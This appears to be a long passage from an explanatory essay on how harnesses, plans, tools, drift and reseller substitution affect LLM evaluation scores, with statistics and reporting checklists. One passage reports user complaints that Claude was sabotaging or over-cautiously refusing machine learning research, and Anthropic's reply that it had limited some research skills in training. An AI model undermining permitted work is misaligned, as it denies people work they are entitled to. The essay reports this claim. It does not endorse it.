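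OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in that harness. With the two settings enabled, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

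ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how the harness interacts with reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 |

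Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the standard harness and 0.6 in the adapted one, so a tester who used only one harness could not tell how much the effect of effort on these games depends on the setup. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapted harness with reasoning off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapted runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

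In the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 score to count

The choice of harness changes the ranking of the leading models. Mowshowitz's earlier post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness. The other column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per release without naming the harness. Those scores are so much higher that they presumably come from the Provider Adapter harness.

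| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's results table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable leads Astra by almost nine points in the standard harness, but Astra leads by just over two in the results table. Someone who read only a headline such as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) would not know that a second ranking exists.

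ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes comparisons between companies fair because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should solve the games under these conditions.

Another argument is that a clever harness can contain much of the solution. The Decoder described tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

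This is a good objection to harnesses designed for the benchmark, but a weaker one to the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to all users. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions, and neither gives the model any hint about a game.

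Chollet's rule would exclude Schema, a harness described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached about 99% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

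OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is closer to real use, because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex. The human comparison also supports this. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had just been thinking. In the standard harness, the model has a notepad but loses its earlier thoughts.

Different companies' settings still aren't equivalent. Chollet calls this "a potential parity issue" and considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. A small lead in the adapted harness could therefore come from better memory software. Buyers get that software along with the model, but the lead would mislead someone who wants to compare only the models.

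Subscribers who use ChatGPT or Codex get the memory features used to achieve GPT-6's high score, so TNW is only partly right to conclude that OpenAI achieved it with an assembled system but sells a model. Developers may not get these features, because OpenAI only recommends that they retain reasoning and use its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API. Two programs that both use "the API" can therefore differ in the same way as ARC Prize's two harnesses.

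Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW acknowledges that its own coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which appears to come from the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. The two sets aren't interchangeable, since Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness.

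### Four models through Perplexity

Using one interface for every model may reduce the parity problem without solving it. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad took this approach in a study published in November 2026. A script opened Perplexity in a browser, selected a model, started a new thread for each question and attached the figure if there was one. Across the Persian and English versions of 433 questions, GPT-5 scored 79.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, Grok 4 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.3%.

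The researchers list what they could not control:

- Perplexity didn't show the snapshot, temperature, maximum output length or system prompt.
- They didn't switch off web search, and the exams and answer keys were already public, so a model could have looked up an answer.
- Perplexity could change any of the hidden settings without notice, which rules out an exact repeat of the study.
- They ran each model only once in each language.

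Even when models share an interface, its hidden settings may affect some more than others. A limit on output length, for instance, would hurt a model that reasons at length more than one that answers briefly. The 8.7-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude could therefore be partly due to Perplexity's settings. The researchers similarly limit their claim, describing their results as a ranking of the four systems through this interface in October 2025.

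They also advise treating the scores as upper limits on what the models could do without looking anything up. That makes sense for web search, because it can supply answers. But an unsuitable system prompt or a tight output limit could have lowered the scores, so the models might have done better through their makers' APIs.

Each model chose the same option in both languages on only 75% to 83% of questions. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the language and how much from ordinary variation between runs. The response times also depend on both the model and the service. GPT-5's median of 57.8 seconds includes any time spent waiting in Perplexity's queue or searching the web, so it is a poor measure of the model's own speed.

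### Changes the tester can't see

A tester who always uses the same route can still end up with a different system. ARC Prize's results include two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tested about five weeks apart:

| Version | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, 10 September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| V4.1 Flash 1017, 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

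If a service replaced the first version with the second under the same menu name, a tester would see no change on ARC-AGI-1 but a difference of about five points on ARC-AGI-2. Drift, the gradual or sudden change in a service over time, can therefore be noticeable on one kind of task and absent on another, which makes repeating a few easy questions a poor way to look for it.

Companies also fix particular weaknesses between tests. After the voting test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's October error rate may already be out of date.

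Users often suspect changes they can't prove. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, November 2026) reported complaints that Claude was undermining machine learning research. The developer Pietro Schirano claimed that it did so "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", when the model is running for users. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

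A limit from training is part of the model, so it should appear in both the app and the API and stay the same as long as the snapshot does, whereas a limit applied at serving time could vary by route, user or date. A tester can't tell from one bad answer which kind of limit caused it. Only repeated tests of the same snapshot on different routes and dates could help tell them apart, and even those would miss a serving-time limit that Anthropic applied everywhere.

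Service faults can lower a score without changing the model. The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026) counted about 20 incidents on Anthropic's status page in the first 24 days of August 2026. The website is openly critical of AI companies, but its count comes from Anthropic's own records. The incidents ranged from degraded performance to a major outage that affected Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code.

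If a harness marks failed requests as wrong, a model that would have scored 80% scores 76% when 5% of its requests fail at random. Excluding the failures avoids this, but it can bias the score if long or difficult questions fail more often. According to The AI Downside, failed requests in the app also counted towards paying users' weekly limits, so a tester could run out of quota sooner.

### Checking which model an API serves

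Some developers buy access from resellers, which pass requests on to a model's maker or to another supplier. *KBF* (2026) explains that a reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly use a much cheaper one, because the reseller controls where each request goes and the customer can't check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated such "shadow APIs" and reports deceptive claims about which models they serve.

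*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether an API runs the genuine model, using only one request to the API for each prompt. In a basic rank test, an auditor might get 99 answers to a prompt from the genuine model and one from the API, then rank all 100 by a numerical score. If the API runs the genuine model under the same settings, its answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Over 200 prompts, about 20 of the API's answers should fall in the lowest tenth. If 50 do, the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

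The test can also detect smaller changes, including extra training and quantization, which stores the numbers in a model less precisely to save memory and money. But an unusual result doesn't prove fraud, because a different temperature or hidden instruction could also shift the ranks.

*KBF* looks for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor first uses the official API to find questions that the genuine model answers the same way every time, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently. A question about an obscure date might work well. The auditor then sends the same questions to the reseller and compares the answers.

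A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests, or by using the genuine model whenever a request looks like a test. If a reseller sends a random 10% of requests to a model that scores 20 points lower, the average score falls by only two points, which most evaluators would treat as noise.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that checks based only on a model's answers or style often miss realistic model substitutions, because similar models behave alike. It proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret verification material and check the reasoning summaries shown to users. Few evaluators will have such an auditor. Buying access directly from the model's maker is easier and at least prevents a reseller from switching models.

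## How to separate the effects of tier, files and tools

A tester who knows which model is answering can measure what the file and the code tool each contribute by asking the same questions with every combination of the two. Adding a second model makes three features with two settings each: the weaker or stronger model, the actual file or a description of it, and code execution on or off. Statisticians call testing all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations a crossed or factorial experiment.

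The API suits this design best because a developer can switch off code execution by leaving the tool out of the request. In a chat app, the tester may only be able to ask the model not to run code. To compare plans, the tester can use a free and a paid account in place of the two models, but the result will reflect everything that differs between the plans.

Upload quotas also make the full experiment slow in an app. On a free ChatGPT account, running 200 questions with two uploads each, one with code execution and one without, would take 134 days. Running the full experiment through the API and a small sample in the app is more practical.

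The tester should write one description per file before seeing any answers, and include the same kinds of detail each time (column names, number of rows, range of values). Otherwise, a helpful tester might put the answer to a hard question into the description.

### The value of code with and without the file

In this invented example, one model answers 200 questions about company spreadsheets. It can answer some from the description alone, such as which columns it would need for a quarterly total.

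| | Code off | Code on | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| File attached | 55% | 80% | +25 |
| Gain from the file | +15 | +38 | +23 |

Code is worth 2 points without the file and 25 points with it. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

80 − 55 − 42 + 40 = 23 points

If the effects of the two features added up, the model would score 40 + 15 + 2 = 57% with both. It scores 80% because a program can process the rows only when it has them.

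A tester who changes one feature at a time can't detect this. If the tester starts with neither feature, adding code raises the score by only 2 points, and the tester would conclude that code is hardly worth having. If the tester starts with both, removing code lowers the score by 25 points, and removing the file instead lowers it by 38. Those drops add up to 63 points, although the two features together raise the score by only 40.

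The two gains from code average 13.5 points, which is not the gain users get either with files attached or without them. The average is useful only if about half of the intended users attach their files.

Averages over several models can mislead in the same way. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) tested 24 models with all eight combinations of three changes to their instructions. The changes were meant to make models use data they already had instead of calling a search tool. Two of them each helped by about 20 points on average, so the averages gave no reason to prefer either. But one raised GPT-5-nano's result by 80.9 points, and the other raised GPT-5.2's by 85.6.

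An interaction can also be impossible to measure if the questions are too easy or too hard. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace tested each of three scaffolds with each of five models. He predicted that a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting would help most on questions with attached documents. To test this, he subtracted the scaffold's gain on the other questions from its gain on the document questions, the same kind of calculation that gave the 23 points above.

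The prediction failed, but the test was weak. Only 16 questions had documents. On the harder ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with the simplest scaffold, so planning could not raise their scores, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on documents with every scaffold. A small pilot could have shown which questions left room for improvement.

### Running the experiment

**Repeated runs.** The same setup can score noticeably differently on different days. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from coding agents run ten times each on the same 500 tasks. For any one setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, and for one model it lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Repeating the questions is therefore a better remedy than changing the temperature.

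Repeating questions has diminishing returns because it doesn't add new ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which questions are spread evenly from those the model never answers correctly to those it always does. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Three runs of the eight combinations on 200 questions would take 4,800 answers. The tester should average the three answers to each question before any further analysis, since they don't count as three independent questions.

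For each question, the tester should run all eight combinations of tier, files and tools close together, in random order, each in a new chat with memory off. An outage or model update is then likely to affect all combinations about equally.

Giving a model a tool can change its behaviour even when it doesn't call the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on questions that didn't need the tool they had been given. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99.6% of the questions without a tool and 59.4% with one, although it called the tool in only 19.4% of cases. Grok 4.1 Fast answered nearly all of them with or without the tool.

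The log should therefore contain any program the model ran for each answer, and that program's output. For the file, the tester can use the invented-detail check described earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests because pass rates alone don't explain why an agent fails.

Dropping the runs in which the model had the code tool but didn't use it would bias the comparison, because a model may skip the tool mainly on easy questions. The main result should include every run, and the tester can report separately how often the model used the tool.

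How an evaluation counts technical failures can also change the result. An error in Anthropic's API disrupted many of Starace's runs with the two more complex scaffolds. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points when he counted failed attempts as wrong, and 28 points when he left out the attempts affected by the error. On the easier questions, leaving them out reduced the gap from 13 points to 3. He published both versions, which lets readers see how much the results depend on this choice.

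Each combination of tier, files and tools should have the same token limit, and attached files and program output should count towards it. If the model can use 20,000 tokens without code execution and 200,000 with it, the extra tokens may explain part of the gain.

Giving every setup the same token limit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some setups use far more tokens than others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 depending on the harness, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. A tight limit would have cut off the harnesses that used the most tokens and made the gap in pass rates look larger.

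A tester can check whether a token limit is lowering a score by raising the limit. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task in both Claude Code and a simpler scaffold. The score with Claude Code still seemed to be rising at that limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The result barely changed, which suggests that the original limit had not lowered Claude Code's score.

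### The uncertainty of a paired comparison

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with and without a tool, once each:

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 104 | 26 |
| Wrong with the tool | 10 | 60 |

The score rises from 57% to 65%. The 164 questions with the same result in both conditions don't affect the gain, which is

(26 − 10) / 200 = 8 points

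Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary between similar sets of questions, also depends on the questions where the results differ:

√(26 + 10 − (26 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.0295

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.8 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. The tool probably helps, but the gain could be too small to justify paying for the tool or large enough to change a ranking.

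If the tester treated the two scores as coming from different questions, the interval would be wider, from about −1.5 to 17.5 points, and would include zero. Pairing narrows it because the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that two models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, but that 2 to 4 points is typically enough with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

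The interval of 2 to 14 points was calculated as if the 200 questions were unrelated. If they consist of ten questions about each of 20 workbooks, one unreadable workbook could spoil ten answers. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error of a score about 1.9 times as large on one benchmark and three times as large on another. If the standard error doubled here, the interval would run from about −4 to 20 points.

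Testing many effects also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The exact version of McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.011 for 26 against 10, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But an experiment with three features has seven effects: three for the separate features, three for pairs of features and one for all three together. A simple correction divides the threshold by seven, which lowers it to 0.007, and the result is no longer significant. A tester who cares mainly about code execution should say so before collecting the data.

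*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for paired tests and such corrections. In a reanalysis of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a simple gain because an interaction combines the noise of four scores instead of two. In the spreadsheet example, if the tester ignored the pairing, the 25-point gain from code with the file would have a margin of about ±9 points, and the 23-point interaction would have a margin of about ±13. To use the pairing, the tester can calculate the interaction for each question and average the results. An interaction of 5 points would still be hard to detect with 200 questions.

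### Finding dangerous abilities

In a test for dangerous abilities, a weak setup can make a model fail where an attacker with better tools would succeed.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a finished model, including better prompts, a Python interpreter, internet access, choosing the best of several answers and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research finding that such methods can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. The effort put into elicitation should also reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model, as it does in a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

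A test with a low token limit can easily miss an ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

The gains from elicitation have varied widely. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, using a simple agent. OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a raw model to follow instructions, had a large effect, while METR's work on tools and prompts added little. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

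| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2024 | GPT-4 before and after post-training | 5% to 30% |
| METR, March 2024 | GPT-4 with a basic agent and with METR's best one | 30% to 38%, not significant |
| AISI, late 2024 models | Minimal scaffold and best external scaffold | Almost 40% higher |
| METR, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold and in Claude Code | No clear difference |
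| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 in its worst and best scaffold, harder questions | 56% to 84% |
| AISI, 2026 | Best cyber time horizon at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens | About 2 hours to 14 hours |

METR started from a reasonable agent in both cases, so its two results don't show that the setup hardly matters. In the 2024 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. A careless setup can therefore lower scores by more than an expert setup raises them.

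The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict in AISI's figures. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks. It measured from the largest budgets that evaluators normally use, about 7 million and 16 million tokens, where the models had already made most of the gain.

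On other tests, the normal budgets were too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger ones added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 on HealthBench, a medical test. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems. The researchers also gave credit if any of a model's submitted answers was right, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one. That is reasonable when measuring how much a model could help an attacker, who can try each answer, but it overstates how well the model would serve a patient who would act on the last one.

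### Testing what the public uses

A study of what the public gets from AI should give most weight to the free versions, because most people don't pay. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) reports that about 3% of Bank of America households were paying for AI services, in February 2026 according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). This figure covers one bank's customers, so it is only an estimate for US households in general, but CBS News reported a similar figure of 2% from the bank PNC.

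Surveys give much higher numbers. According to Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free*, 22% of consumers in US homes with internet access said in the second quarter of 2026 that they used a paid version. Some of them have access through an employer, and that access doesn't appear in household payments. A study of what people buy for themselves should use a figure near 3%, while a study that includes AI at work needs a higher figure.

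The calculation also has to exclude households that don't use AI. If half of all households use it, the 3% that pay make up 6% of the households that use it. Suppose the free version scores 60% on a test and the paid version scores 80%. The average user then gets 0.94 × 60 + 0.06 × 80 = 61.2%. If subscribers ask five times as many questions as free users, they account for about 24% of all questions, and the average answer scores 64.8%. Researchers therefore have to specify whether a score describes the average user or the average answer.

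The questions should also be typical of how people use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, about four in ten US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for work. A test of only spreadsheet tasks would poorly represent the first group, even if it used the right mix of plans.

### Equal tools or each system's best setup

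An evaluator comparing models from different companies has to decide whether to give every model the same tools or give each the setup that suits it best. On ARC-AGI-3, this choice reversed the order of the two leading models. The scores below, from the harder questions in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, show a similar effect. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The ReAct scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are calculated from their best scores and the published gaps. The Opus scores leave out the attempts affected by the API error.

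| Model | ReAct | Best of three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 69% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% |

When all three models use ReAct, Opus is about 20 points behind GPT-5.5. When each uses its best scaffold, the three are within four points, which is too close to rank them on 86 questions. The ReAct setup also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gains in the last column aren't only due to how the scaffolds organise the work.

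The main argument for equal tools is that they keep the evaluator's skill out of the result. An evaluator who spends three weeks tuning one system and an afternoon on another will partly measure that difference in effort. In its 2024 study, METR focused mostly on improving its GPT-4 agents and reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5, and warned that this might have exaggerated the gap between the two models.

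But a shared setup can unintentionally favour one model. In preliminary tests, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one. Using ReAct for both models would therefore have favoured Opus 4.5, and using Triframe for both would have favoured GPT-5.

A company's own software isn't always the best setup for testing its model. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex without a human present, the model still often ended by offering the user further help. Codex is mostly for people who check the work as it happens, so a test without them may underestimate its performance.

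Researchers who give every model the same tools should test the models in two different shared setups to see whether the ranking holds. Evaluators who compare systems at their best setups, for buyers or for safety tests, should spend about the same time and money on each system.

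## What an evaluation report should state

Readers can only interpret a score if they know which system produced it. Identifying the system in a test of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini takes about a dozen facts. A tester can write most of them down in a few minutes on the day of the test, but may be unable to recover them a month later, when the menus and plans have changed.

### The minimum record

| Item | What to state | Reason |
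|---|---|---|
| Product and plan | The app, the plan, and whether the account is personal or belongs to a company | The plan limits the choice of model and effort, and a company's administrator can change the settings |
| Model and snapshot | The exact API name, or the label in the app's menu | "Latest" could give two Plus subscribers different models on the same day |
| Dates | The first and last day of testing | A company can replace the model or change how the app handles files |
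| Route of access | Website, mobile app, API or reseller, and which part of the app | Instructions, memory and safety filters differ between routes |
| Reasoning effort | The selected level, or "default" | Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's physics score by about 12 points |
| Tools | Which tools the model could use, and how often it used them | A model with a code tool may still calculate in text |
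| Files | The file type, and whether the tester attached, pasted or described the contents | Charts, page headers or later rows may never reach the model |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the required answer format and any standing instructions | Wording and answer format affect the score |
| Memory | On or off, and whether each question had a new chat | A correction to one answer can carry over to a later question |
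| Limits | Caps on uploads, tokens, time or programs | A cap can cut off an answer that would have been right |
| Fallbacks | Any limit notice, and what the tester did next | A weaker model may have answered the remaining questions |
| Runs | Attempts per question, how the tester combined them, and how failures counted | A single run can be several points too high or too low |
| Cost | Subscription or API charges, and hours of work | Readers can judge whether they could repeat the test or afford the same setup |

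If an evaluation was run in an app, the report should list the model's menu label (such as "GPT-6" at "High") separately from the name on the company's help page (such as GPT-6 Sol), which may be out of date.

### A vague sentence rewritten in full

The methods section of a study might describe a test in an app like this: "We uploaded 40 spreadsheets to ChatGPT and asked 120 questions about them." A full version, with invented details, could read:

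> From 1 to 3 December 2026, one tester asked ChatGPT 120 questions about 40 Excel workbooks on its website, using a personal Plus account. The tester selected GPT-6 at High in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's help page listed this option as GPT-6 Sol on 3 December, and the app did not show the model snapshot. The tester asked every question once a day, each time in a new chat with one .xlsx file attached and no text besides the question. Memory was off and the custom instructions were empty. OpenAI's own instructions were not visible. The model could run Python and search the web. The saved chats show Python code in 318 of the 360 answers and a web search in six. No limit notice appeared. Four uploads failed, and the tester repeated them the same day. The three daily scores averaged 78%. The test required one month's subscription and about 15 hours of work. The archive contains all questions,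 chats and screenshots.

The short version would be equally true of a free account running GPT-5.6 Luna or a Pro account running GPT-6 Astra. Readers of the full version also learn that ChatGPT gave 42 answers, about 12%, without running a program. Anyone who wants to know why some totals were wrong could start with those chats.

A report on a test through the API would give the model name used in the request instead of the plan and menu label. It could also include the exact system prompt, the token limit and the list of tools.

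### What GUIDE-LLM covers

The existing checklist closest to this record is *GUIDE-LLM*, for behavioural and social science. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in the journal Nature Human Behaviour in June 2026, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). A panel of 68 experts rated the candidate items, and a larger panel of 80 voted on the revised list. Each item needed more than two thirds of the votes. Five of the 14 items that passed concern the model and its setup:

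- **B.1** covers the model's name, provider, size, exact version and date of access. A generic label such as "ChatGPT" is not enough.
- **B.2** covers the route of access, such as an API or a web interface, and whether the researchers used one continuing chat or separate calls.
- **B.3** covers settings such as temperature, maximum tokens, reasoning effort and the number of runs.
- **B.4** covers additions such as retrieval, web search and tool calling.
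- **B.5** covers memory that persists between sessions.

Two further items cover the exact prompts and any system-wide instructions.

The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues has no item for the subscription plan, the way a file reached the model or a fallback to another model. They developed it mainly for text-only models, which may explain why it has no item for files. Item B.4 has a box for tool calling but no place to record how often the model called a tool. Researchers comparing free and paid ChatGPT could complete every item without naming either plan, although a careful author would probably add the plans under B.2.

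Transcripts and computing costs are optional because they did not get enough votes. For a test in a chat app, transcripts should be compulsory, because the tester has no request log and the saved chat may be the only evidence that a program ran.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, partly fills the gap on files by requiring researchers to report what data they gave the model and how they preprocessed it. These details would show that someone had converted a workbook to text, but not that an app had dropped the charts after upload.

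### Checklists in medicine and safety testing

TRIPOD-LLM, a health care guideline, is longer. According to the abstract of *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, it has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and 14 of the main items apply to every type of study. The summary in *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) mentions the model's identity and specifications, the evaluation settings, the prompts and the role of human assessors. It doesn't mention subscription plans, attachments or code tools, though an author could describe attachments and code tools under evaluation settings.

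CHART is a reporting checklist for studies of chatbots that give clinical advice. Researchers can use it alongside TRIPOD-LLM, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) does in testing AI agents on medical evidence. Completing both checklists still leaves the training data of the tested models unreported.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding standard for reporting tools in safety tests. It has 28 criteria for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, a report must state whether the model had tools. For tests of agents, it should also describe the tools and the environment. To get full credit, it must give the token or time limits and the sampling settings.

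STREAM also requires a report to give results under other major conditions, such as different access to tools, or to state that the evaluators tested no others. This is more useful than a list of tools for judging what a tool contributed, because the results can include scores with and without it.

| Item | GUIDE-LLM | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription plan | No item | No item |
| Route of access | Included | No item |
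| Memory | Included | No item |
| Tools available | Included | Included |
| How often the model used them | No item | No item |
| File format and route | Retrieval only | No item |
| Active safeguards | Under "other adaptations" | Included |
| Token or time limits | Included where relevant | Needed for full credit |
| Fallbacks | No item | No item |
| Cost | Optional | No item |

Leaving out plans makes sense for STREAM, because developers often test a model before anyone can subscribe to it.

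Companies that develop general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the code. A university or newspaper that tests ChatGPT has no reporting duties under the code, so authors and editors decide whether to tell readers which subscription plan the tester used.

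### How often studies report these details

Most published studies of language models would fail even a short checklist. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024.

| Detail | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 246 (100%) |
| Full prompts | 101 (41.1%) |
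| Date of access | 88 (35.8%) |
| Exact version | 68 (27.6%) |
| Whether the researchers used an API | 62 (25.2%) |
| Number of attempts | 56 (22.8%) |

Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence against checklists, because the review covered only about five months after the guideline was published, and many of the later papers were probably finished before their authors could have read it.

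A smaller review suggests that the problem has continued in medicine. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of cancer chatbots. None gave its full prompts, one reported the system prompt, and two reported the model's settings.

Public benchmark results are often even less complete. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and checked each group for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the groups. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, no entry recorded the limits on the evaluation.

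The 96.5% probably overstates how much evaluators left out. Some recent models don't let users set a temperature, so an empty field can be correct. The researchers also took some results from leaderboards, which may omit details given in the original papers.

A comparison within the same data avoids the first problem. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

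Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Unless the reports state their settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference came from the effort level, the tools or chance.

Developers' safety reports contain more detail but still have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed at the time, but none fully described the company's elicitation.

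One of their examples shows why the record should include the answer format. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a test on laboratory problems in virology, with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. When the test's designers required the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point difference that did not appear in the easier format.

None of these audits separately reports how many studies named the subscription plan or stated whether a tool had run. Only about a quarter of the radiology studies stated whether they used an API, so the share that named a plan is unlikely to be high.

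### Settings that testers can't verify

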